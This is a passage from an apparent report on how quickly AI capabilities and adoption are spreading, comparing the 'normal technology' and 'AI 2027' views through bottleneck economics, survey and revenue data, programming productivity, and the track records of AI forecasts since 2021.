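They agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives. They define this as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything people can, but faster and more cheaply. Until then, when AI takes over a task, the people who did it can usually move to another, and something else becomes the bottleneck. They also agreed that if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the result would not be normal at all.

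They also had similar expectations for this decade. They thought AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Yet none of them would have been very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. They expected strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. The AI Futures Project abandoned this last expectation a year later, when it moved its forecast dates earlier.

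The statement shows that the two sides disagree about capability as well as diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. They do not believe a company can build strong AGI in a laboratory, because they think AI will have to learn from long use in the world. The *AI 2027* team expects automated AI research to supply most of what AI still lacks.

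### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Both sides say that something else becomes the bottleneck once AI automates part of a job. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones describe how much such bottlenecks matter. A simplified version of their model has many equally important tasks. If x is the amount of each task that people or machines do, output is

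Y = (average of x^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

The symbol σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At an elasticity of one half, a task that becomes 10% cheaper than the others leads people to use only about 5% more of it relative to them. In that case ρ is −1, and the formula becomes

Y = 1 / (average of 1/x)

Suppose that x is 1 for every task at first, so output is also 1. AI then makes 80% of the tasks effectively free. Firms can do as much of those tasks as they like, so for them 1/x falls to zero. The other 20% still need people. If workers stay where they are, x is still 1 for those tasks, and

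Y = 1 / (0.2 × 1) = 5

If the displaced workers all move to the remaining tasks, five times as many people do them. Then x is 5, and

Y = 1 / (0.2 × 1/5) = 25

Output rises fivefold in one case and 25-fold in the other, so a large part of the gain depends on whether people can retrain and change jobs. Retraining and job changes were among the slow parts of electrification.

The result depends even more on the elasticity.

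| Elasticity of substitution | Output if workers stay | Output if workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 1.7 | 8.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 25 |
| 0.75 | 125 | 625 |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit |

At an elasticity of zero, the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions, like a recipe in which free flour doesn't produce more cakes without more eggs. At an elasticity of 1 or more, enough of the free tasks can make up for any shortage of the others, so nothing limits output. Between these extremes, the remaining 20% of tasks hold back the whole economy, by an amount that depends heavily on the elasticity.

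If the elasticity is one half, AI adds much more to output by learning new tasks than by getting better at those it already does. If AI increases the work done on its 80% of tasks tenfold, and workers stay in their current tasks, total output rises to about 3.6 times its original level. Another tenfold improvement at the same tasks raises it only to 4.8 times, and further improvement can't raise it above 5. If AI also takes over half of the remaining tasks, that limit rises to 10. If workers can move between tasks, the limit rises from 25 to 100.

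Both teams could accept this model and still disagree about the future. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that some tasks will still need people, institutions or time. They also point out that automated tasks become cheap and lose economic value, so people turn to the tasks that remain. *AI 2027* forecasts that almost no such tasks will remain, so the bottleneck will almost disappear.

Bottlenecks also do not make the effects small. A 25-fold increase works out to nearly 7% growth a year if spread over fifty years, and more than 17% if spread over twenty. The model gives the size of the gain, and the speed of diffusion determines how long it takes. The elasticity may also rise over time as firms redesign work around whatever is expensive.

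Limited computing power could also slow AI research itself. Cotra's square-root formula for research labour and computing power assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between them, so enough AI labour could speed up progress without limit. If the elasticity were one half and the two inputs had equal weight, then without more computing power, extra labour could at most double the rate of progress. Cotra estimated that Anthropic's algorithms were already improving two to three times as fast as before. If that is right, then probably either the elasticity is above one half or labour has more than half the weight.

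### Erdil's case for a longer wait

Ege Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, also expects bottlenecks to slow AI down, but he reasons mostly from revenue and computing power. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, April 2025), he gave a median estimate of about twenty years until AI could do all the work people can do remotely, and about a 30% chance of this happening within ten years.

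Americans earn around $7.4 trillion a year in jobs that people can do from home, and Erdil estimates the world total at about $20 trillion. He then asks when the revenue of NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, would reach $20 trillion. If it kept growing by the same percentage each year, it would take seven or eight years. But since early 2023, NVIDIA's annual revenue had been growing by a roughly constant amount, about $80 billion a year. At that rate, it would take some 250 years, an estimate Erdil considers far too pessimistic.

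Erdil's own forecast lies between the two. He expects the growth rate to fall by about 30% each time revenue doubles, so each doubling takes 1.43 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, seven doublings take about 26 years, compared with seven years at a constant growth rate. He cites internet companies as a precedent, since their revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and grew much more slowly after 2000.

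Erdil's forecast extrapolates a trend but adjusts for a slowdown, the kind of adjustment that misled experts on solar power. However, NVIDIA's percentage growth had already begun to fall when Erdil wrote, whereas solar costs were still falling as fast as ever. Later revenue figures can test his forecast more directly than benchmarks can.

His second argument concerns how much computing AI would need. He estimates that a human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second. By that measure, all of NVIDIA's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 matched only about four million brains. AI companies were also earning only about $10,000 a year for each high-end chip, close to the world's average income per person, so their systems were not yet vastly more productive than people. He estimates that in twenty years, $10 trillion a year could buy roughly ten times the computing power of all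 human brains. The estimate for the brain is very uncertain, and AI might need much less computing than a brain to do the same work.

Erdil doubts that AI companies could escape these limits by automating their own research. He argues that a researcher's job is messier than the tasks in coding tests, and that experiments need computing power as well as ideas. Many software improvements work only at a large scale, so researchers cannot discover them through small experiments. He calls these arguments "not very strong", and gave a 10% chance that, within a decade, algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months without much more computing power.

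Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, Erdil eventually expects explosive growth. He thinks that once AI has automated much of the economy, the extra output will pay for more chips, more data and more AI. In his account, broad diffusion sets off the acceleration, whereas *AI 2027* places the acceleration before broad diffusion.

### What economists forecast

Economists who expect powerful AI do not necessarily expect rapid growth. The working paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey about the American economy that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2026), the survey included 69 leading economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public.

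Survey respondents estimated how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were by 2030. In the moderate scenario, AI can run semi-autonomous research laboratories by then. Economists gave that scenario a 47% chance and rapid progress a 14% chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey.

Yet the median respondent in every group expected the economy to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with a typical medium-run forecast of 2.0%. After ten years, that difference would make the economy about 5% larger. The respondents expected substantial progress in capability but a modest change in growth, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor predict.

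Economists in the survey also predicted what would happen if progress were rapid and AI surpassed people at many mental and physical tasks. They expected major increases in growth and in wealth inequality, and a large fall in the share of people who work or look for work. They thought retraining would bring roughly 2.8 million people back into the labour force and add 0.2 percentage points to growth. So even economists who doubt AI will advance that fast do not think slow diffusion would cancel out its effects if it did.

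The survey closed before much of the evidence of faster AI progress in 2026. In July, sixteen Nobel laureates and other economists and AI researchers signed a statement warning that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). The statement shows that many eminent economists take rapid diffusion seriously, though not what a typical economist now believes, because the signatories selected themselves.

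### Evidence that would separate the two accounts

Both teams expected AI to do very well on benchmarks and to find large numbers of users, so news of either fits both accounts, even though people treat it as decisive. The table lists observations on which their arguments lead to different predictions.

| Observation | If AI is a normal technology | If the *AI 2027* team is right |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of research at AI companies | Gains level off as other inputs become scarce | Gains keep growing as AI takes over more of the research |
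| AI in an unfamiliar workplace | It needs long practice and data from each organisation | It learns the job about as quickly as a good new employee |
| Time from a new capability to reorganised work | It stays long even as models improve | It gets shorter with each generation of models |
| Approvals, trials and new factories | They take about as long as before | AI finds ways to shorten many of them |

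The first observation concerns capability, and the last two concern diffusion. Results at a company could therefore confirm the *AI 2027* team's view of research while results in hospitals and factories confirmed Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the economy. The second observation is the most useful link between capability and diffusion, because it would show whether skills AI gains in a laboratory carry over to ordinary work.

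Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into an early warning system for capabilities that could transform particular fields. Members of both teams were also working on shared measures when they published their statement.

The third observation needs the most careful interpretation. If law firms took six years to reorganise around the models of 2024 but only two to reorganise around those of 2027, more capable AI might have removed the obstacles, as Alexander predicts. But the firms might also have learned from their first attempt, as British factories learned from American ones. A better comparison would be between similar firms reorganising for the first time, some around the older models and others around the newer ones.

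## How fast is AI spreading so far?

The number of people who have tried AI and the amount they spend on it have grown very fast, but its effects have spread much more slowly. More than half of American adults use generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose about fivefold during 2026. But American workers use it in only about 6% of their working hours, and it has not yet had a large effect on national productivity.

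### People who have tried it

The first nationally representative American surveys of generative AI use began in August 2024. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) reported that 45% of people aged 18 to 64 used it by late that year. Among workers, 27% had used it for work in the previous week, and 10% used it every workday. An update, *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025), put the share of adults under 65 who used generative AI at 54.6%, ten points higher than a year earlier.

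The economists also compared early use of generative AI with early use of personal computers and the internet. About 20% of adults used a personal computer three years after IBM launched its PC in 1981, and about 30% used the internet three years after it opened to commercial traffic in 1995. More than 50% used generative AI within three years of ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

AI has also spread faster than the PC at work, though the gap is smaller. In November 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release, about 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). The economist Alan Krueger found in *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure* (1993) that 25% of workers used a computer at work in 1984 and 37% in 1989. So generative AI reached a slightly larger share of workers in three years than computers had eight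 years after the IBM PC's release. Krueger's figures include older machines, such as mainframe terminals, so the share using PCs was even lower.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that this comparison ignores price and hours of use. An IBM PC cost at least $1,565 in 1981, while anyone with a web browser could try ChatGPT for free. A typist who got a word processor in 1984 may have used it all day, while many people who use AI at work use it for a few minutes. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI could have spread more slowly than the PC when measured by hours of use. That is possible, but Krueger's figures don't show how long people spent at their computers.

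### Deployment and diffusion

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that "deployment is not diffusion". A company deploys a model by making it available, which it can do for hundreds of millions of people overnight. Diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. For example, almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning (or "thinking") models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day.

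They especially criticize a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, much faster than several well-known services. Of these, Facebook, Instagram and Twitter are social networks, which are of little use until other people join. Spotify at first required an invitation, and Netflix started with a small catalogue and charged a subscription. The chart also stops after two months, when most users were curious early adopters. ChatGPT apparently took another year to reach 200 million users. Threads, a social network from Instagram's owner, at first grew at least as fast as ChatGPT but then disappointed.

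Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the chart is poor evidence of diffusion, since companies can't reorganise in two months. But the slowdown they describe did not last. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week. Their example of the thinking models is also out of date. Users originally had to pick these models from a menu, and Narayanan and Kapoor report that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 switched to them automatically. This change removed the obstacle almost at once, but it didn't require users to change how they worked.

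### Revenue

Revenue is better evidence of sustained use, because customers who get nothing from a product usually stop paying for it. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) tracks the annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which is their recent revenue extrapolated over a full year. Their combined annualised revenue was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. You and Bye conclude that both companies are growing about as fast as any company of their size ever has, or faster.

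Revenue kept growing in the autumn. Anthropic reported annualised revenue of about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, put OpenAI's at about $70 billion. Together that is about $150 billion, though the two figures are not quite comparable because, when customers buy through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price and OpenAI counts only its own share.

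Anthropic warned in the same filing that its growth may slow sharply (Ehsan 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*). Companies usually include such warnings when they sell shares, but there are other reasons to expect a slowdown. You and Bye suggest that the surge in 2026 may have come from coding agents, AI systems that program on their own, which became good enough for widespread use in late 2025. Most programmers who want such an agent may soon have one, so growth could slow.

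Future revenue growth depends partly on whether each major improvement in AI attracts many new customers. If agents become as useful to accountants and lawyers as they are to programmers, demand from those professions could pick up as growth among programmers slows, and revenue could keep growing fast for years. If improvements mostly serve existing customers slightly better, growth will slow as it did in earlier industries. Revenue of $100 billion is only about a thousandth of the world economy, so the size of the economy doesn't rule out either outcome.

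### Workers and their employers

The polling company Gallup asks American employees how often they use AI in their jobs.

| How often employees use AI at work | August 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 10% | 16% |
| At least a few times a week | 23% | 32% |
| At least a few times a year | 45% | 53% |

The figures for 2025 come from Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*, and those for 2026 from Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*. In 2023, only 21% of employees used AI at work even occasionally, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Daily use has grown fastest in the past year, so people are doing more than trying it once. Daily use still varies by industry: 44% of employees in technology use AI every day, compared with 29% in finance and between 8% and 17% in most other industries.

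Most of these employees use AI within their existing jobs. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but most notice no change in how much they collaborate. In organisations that have introduced AI, 65% of employees told Gallup it had improved their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there.

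Estimates of how many firms use AI range from a quarter to almost nine in ten. The lowest comes from the US Census Bureau, which asks businesses whether they have used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. The latest figure was 25.0% (Lichtenberg, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, 2026), up from between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026 (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026).

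Other surveys give higher figures largely because they ask different firms. The Census Bureau counts a corner shop and a bank as one business each. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% of firms used AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four rich countries. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September, but according to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026), this kind of estimate covers only firms whose payments go through one company, Ramp. In a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, nearly nine in ten respondents worked at organisations that regularly used AI, and more than a third worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

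Changes in the Census Bureau's question can also look like changes in adoption. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", and in September 2025 about 12% of firms with at least 250 employees said yes. By February 2026, under a broader question, about 30% did, though much of that jump was probably due to the new wording. The rise since then is better evidence of growing adoption. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated that the share of these large firms had reached 40.7% by October. On 19 October the Bureau changed the wording again to comply with an executive order, and it now asks about "Super Intelligence", so the most recent figures also need some caution.

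Some workers seem to use AI without their employers' knowledge. A Census Bureau working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), found that 18% of firms, with 32% of employees, used AI around the end of 2025. Yet about 41% of workers said they used generative AI for work at the time. Even if everyone at the firms that reported using AI used it themselves, nearly a quarter of AI users would be at firms that reported none. The surveys cover somewhat different groups of workers, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. But the gap supports Scott Alexander's point that people can adopt AI without waiting for their institutions, and it suggests that many firms have not yet reorganised anything around AI.

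### Working hours, profits and national output

Bick and colleagues' continuing survey measures how much people use generative AI at work. The St. Louis Fed's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the share of working hours in which people used it rose from 4.1% in the third quarter of 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. Over the same period, workers' estimates of the time it saved them rose from 1.6% to 2.2% of total working hours.

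These averages include people who never use AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of workers had used it for work in the previous week. If all the AI-assisted hours were theirs, they averaged about six and a half hours of AI use in a 40-hour week and saved a little over two hours.

AI use is also spread thinly across different kinds of work. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that in more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But fewer than 3% of individual job tasks have an AI usage rate of 50% or more among the people who do them.

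AI revenue has grown far faster than hours of use. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue rose sixteenfold between the start of 2025 and August 2026, while the surveyed share of work hours assisted by AI rose by only about half in nearly two years. The difference is probably too large to be explained by revenue being worldwide and the survey American. A better explanation is that some customers now spend much more, especially on coding agents, so revenue could overstate how widely AI has spread. The survey could also understate how much AI does, because it measures workers' hours and may miss most of the work an agent does while its user is busy with something else.

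Few firms have seen AI affect their results much. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, McKinsey found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, about the same as before. Yotzov and colleagues found that nine in ten executives said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms in the past three years, but they expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three. The executives themselves used AI for an average of only an hour and a half a week.

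AI's largest visible effect on the national accounts is what companies spend to build it. Lichtenberg reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that annual American investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, a difference equal to 2.1% of GDP. The effect on GDP is smaller because much of the equipment is imported. Goldman also estimates that employment in construction linked to data centres is 319,000 above the normal trend. Companies had blamed AI for 208,000 layoffs by October, although that figure leaves out jobs that firms decided not to fill. The spending on hardware and construction reflects what investors expect from AI, but it doesn't show that other firms have become more productive.

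### Programming

Programming is the best place to look for rapid effects. Programmers already work on computers, they can often test AI's work automatically, and few laws restrict how they do their jobs. Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* describes another Gallup survey, in which people who used AI for coding and automation reported the largest gains in productivity.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is good evidence that a determined firm can change quickly, and that the extra code was not obviously worse. However, developers can partly meet such a target by splitting their work into smaller changes, so the value of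 their work may not have doubled.

The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan reported these findings in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* in September 2026.

Releases can increase so much less than coding because developers also have to decide what to build, review the code, test it with the rest of the program and fix what breaks. Suppose a release takes 100 hours, 36 of them spent writing code. If AI makes the writing 2.8 times as fast, a rise of 180%, those 36 hours fall to about 13. The other 64 hours stay the same, so the release now takes 77 hours, and the same team can produce 30% more releases.

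The real division of hours could be different, and there are other possible explanations. Each release may now contain more code, or programmers may be writing more small tools that they never publish. If so, the number of releases understates what they gained. Downloads are an even less direct measure of that gain, because people have only so much use for new software, however easy it is to write.

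AI could eventually speed up the remaining steps too. If the other 64 hours of work also went 2.8 times as fast, releases would rise by the full 180%. Coding agents already do some testing and reviewing, so the gap between code and releases may narrow. If it doesn't narrow as the agents improve, that would be strong evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view, since programming has fewer outside obstacles than most work.

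### How does this compare with electricity?

American factories began using electric motors decades before manufacturing productivity rose sharply. The table compares AI's record so far with that pattern.

| Measure | Latest figure | Does it fit the electricity pattern? |
|---|---|---|
| Adults under 65 who use generative AI | 54.6% in 2025 | No, much faster |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | About $150 billion a year, up fivefold in 2026 | No, much faster |
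| Employees who use AI daily | 16%, up from 10% a year earlier | Cannot yet tell |
| Firms that use AI | 25% | No, faster, though many use it only a little |
| Working hours that involve AI | 6.3% | Cannot yet tell |
| Employees who strongly agree AI has transformed work at organisations that use it | 14% | Yes |
| Companies reporting any effect on profit | 37%, with little change | Yes |
| Programming | Up to 180% more coding activity, 30% more releases | Yes, but the change has been much faster |
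| National productivity | No large effect | Cannot yet tell |

AI's share of working hours is the closest match to electricity's share of factory power, because both measure how much work uses the technology. Electricity's share rose from about 5% to 25% in the ten years to 1909. If AI's share follows a logistic curve at its recent pace, the same rise would take about seven years. AI's share would reach half in about 2036, fourteen years after ChatGPT's release, whereas electricity took 35 years to reach half of factory power.

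This projection is very rough because it extrapolates from less than two years of workers' own estimates. AI may never be useful in some kinds of work, and better models could speed up its spread. Still, the projection suggests that even the slower measures of AI use are growing somewhat faster than electricity did. It does not support predictions of a complete change within two or three years.

National productivity figures cannot yet settle the matter because the expected effect is still small. Workers' reported time savings rose by 0.6 percentage points in seven quarters. If they had spent every saved hour on equally useful work, output per hour would have grown about a third of a percentage point faster each year. American productivity growth often varies by more than that from year to year for other reasons, and firms' unmeasured investment in new ways of working could hide some of the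 gain, as in the J-curve.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), Benjamin Todd, who thinks AGI could arrive by 2030, says that he and most other forecasters had not expected AI to change GDP or employment much by now. Weak productivity figures in 2026 are therefore little evidence against rapid change later.

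## Whose forecasts about AI have come true since 2021?

Since 2021, people who expected rapid progress have predicted AI capabilities more accurately than superforecasters and most AI researchers, who usually expected slower progress than occurred. Those who expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now were right, but many of them had also expected AI to improve fast. Nearly everyone underestimated AI companies' revenue, and forecasts about politics and public opinion were inaccurate.

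### Tournaments and surveys on capability

In the summer of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast threats to humanity. The questions included several about AI over the next few years. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on the first 38 of the 172 questions to have known answers. The table shows the probability each group had given to the AI results that occurred.

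| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters gave these results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Both groups underestimated progress, though the experts did so by less. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that professional forecasters commissioned in 2021 to predict scores on MATH and MMLU had also guessed too low, and had thought scores as high as the actual ones very unlikely.

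The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), repeatedly asks the same people about AI. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public in August and September 2025. Todd joined the panel that August, and in October 2026 he compared its forecasts with what had happened. Most forecasters had expected AI's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it got there in April. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Todd had forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel's forecasts. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

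The pattern was similar on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The most optimistic quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% on its hard problems by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. By Todd's account, AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

Todd is not a neutral judge. In March 2025 he had published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he looks good if most people's forecasts were too slow. But he also scored his own forecasts and found that several were too slow.

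The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. A foundation chose these seven problems in 2000 and offered a million dollars for solving each. AI solved one of them in September 2026, less than two years after the survey. Williams notes that in November an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven.

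The LEAP experts were closer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Spread evenly over fifteen years, that is about 6% for any one year, so the experts thought a solution in 2026 possible but unlikely, and an early success doesn't refute their forecast. In the summer of 2026, with more evidence available, top human and AI forecasters still gave only a 5% chance of a solution that year, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). Todd had estimated a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

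One group did much better on benchmarks. Around the start of 2025, 421 people, mostly recruited through a newsletter about AI, answered a survey about the year ahead. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the group's median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, against an actual 40.7%, and that its RE-Bench forecast was also almost exactly right. The group's forecast was too low for a cybersecurity test (62% against 82%) and too high for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software (88% against 81%).

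These people were more optimistic about AI than almost anyone, and on average their errors were small. However, respondents who expected such machines by 2030 forecast the benchmarks no more accurately than those who expected the machines later. Accurate benchmark forecasts are therefore weak evidence of which group is right about the 2030s.

### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about the future of AI. Collier (2026) went through it with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

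The technical parts of Kokotajlo's forecast have held up well. He expected companies to turn text predictors into chatbots, then train them to work through problems by writing notes to themselves, then combine several into what he called "bureaucracies", which people now call agent frameworks. He wrote that by 2025 the exciting work would be in making models run for longer, and that the age of the AI assistant would arrive in 2026. He also predicted American restrictions on selling chips to China, though he expected them in 2024 and they came in 2022. He made the forecast by asking at each stage what the obvious next step would be. He says getting the years right was partly luck.

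Kokotajlo's predictions about society were less accurate. In his story, AI propaganda grows rapidly from 2024, and by 2026 rival political groups use separate versions of the internet. That separation did not happen. He accepts that he was probably wrong about propaganda, though he thinks its real effect is hard to measure. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* calls his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but says his predictions about social impact mostly pointed in the wrong direction.

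The success of *What 2026 Looks Like* doesn't show that detailed scenarios are accurate in general. People remember it because it turned out well, and nobody has tallied the other stories about AI that people wrote in 2021. Still, Kokotajlo published it in advance, with dates, and it described several technical changes in roughly the right order, which is hard to attribute to chance alone.

*AI 2027* is a second test of the same author's method. Its forecasters estimate how fast each measurable quantity has changed compared with the scenario, so a pace of 50% means that a change predicted to take six months took a year. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues put the overall pace at 70 to 90%. The forecasters chose the measures and did the grading themselves, and the overall pace depends on how they average the results. Lifland and Kokotajlo's February estimate was about 65% with each category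 weighted equally, but it rises to 75% with each prediction weighted equally, because nearly half the predictions were about computing power.

The individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 was about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the scenario predicted. The scenario's leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real lead was two months at most. In the scenario, China brings its AI companies together in mid-2026, and Lifland and colleagues saw no sign of that in August. Their largest error was about how much the American public would worry about AI.

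Progress at 70 to 90% of the predicted pace is a good result for a forecast that many readers dismissed as science fiction. But that result covers only the first year and a half of the scenario, when companies mostly built better versions of existing products. The disputed part begins when AI takes over AI research. The first evidence on that part is METR's assessment of Anthropic, whose figures put the AI-driven speed-up ahead of the scenario.

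### Forecasts that were too fast

Some forecasts of rapid AI progress have also failed, including some made by the people with the best records and some by heads of AI companies. In April 2024, Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. In March 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months.

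| Forecast | Made | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| New factories ease the chip shortage (*What 2026 Looks Like*) | August 2021 | 2024 | The shortage got worse |
| AI smarter than any one human (Musk) | April 2024 | End of 2025 | People remained better at many kinds of work |
| 88% on SWE-bench Verified (survey median) | Around the start of 2025 | End of 2025 | 81% |
| AI writes 90% of code (Amodei) | March 2025 | September 2025 | Programmers in most firms still wrote much of their own |
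| 85% on SWE-bench Verified (*AI 2027*) | April 2025 | Mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| China merges its AI projects (*AI 2027*) | April 2025 | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by August |

The chip factories were late because of construction delays, and Kokotajlo agrees that he overestimated how fast companies could build them. Collier suggested to him that people who expect rapid AI progress generally underestimate how long physical work takes. Kokotajlo replied that chip factories were only one case, and that he had also predicted there would be no self-driving cars. That prediction underestimated progress, since Waymo now runs a large driverless service.

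Todd found that company leaders were the main group to be too optimistic, and only slightly. When they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to eighteen months. An error of a year matters a lot to an investor or a programmer, but less in a dispute about whether a change will take five years or fifty.

Some assessments of forecasts of rapid AI progress have been premature. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades the predictions that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made in 2024. In June 2026, it put AI revenue well below the figure he had sketched, about $100 billion a year. By Todd's figures, OpenAI and Anthropic together reached that level the next month. Aschenbrenner's more important prediction, that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, is still unresolved.

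### Effects on the economy and society

Forecasters on both sides, including Todd, expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now. In Kokotajlo's 2021 story, AI adds nothing to economic growth in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that the world in 2027 would be much like 2025. Their forecast has a year to run and is holding up for output and jobs, but mathematics has already changed a great deal between 2025 and late 2026.

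The lack of a large change in national statistics therefore favours neither side, but it does count against predictions of mass unemployment or an economic boom by 2026. Some firms evidently hoped for faster change than they got. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), which collects news relevant to past predictions, describes a plan at Meta, which the company later abandoned, to replace workers with AI agents and cut some teams by 60%.

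Almost all the forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue. The 421 people in the survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an out-of-date starting figure, which explains part of the error, but Epoch AI calculates that a correct figure and the respondents' most optimistic growth rates would still have produced only about $19 billion. Superforecasters on the LEAP panel expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, a level they passed by July. Even *AI 2027* predicted that its leading company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd may be an exception, since his median forecast for the end of 2026 was $225 billion.

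Use of AI at work also grew faster than expected, but by a smaller margin. Most LEAP forecasters thought people would use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

Public opinion moved more slowly than the survey's respondents expected. They predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in 2025 that many people had predicted AI would soon manipulate elections, which had not yet happened, while hardly anyone had predicted the rise of AI companions. This evidence suggests that forecasters of every kind are much better at extrapolating test scores or sales than at predicting how people will react.

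### Can AI out-forecast or out-persuade trained people?

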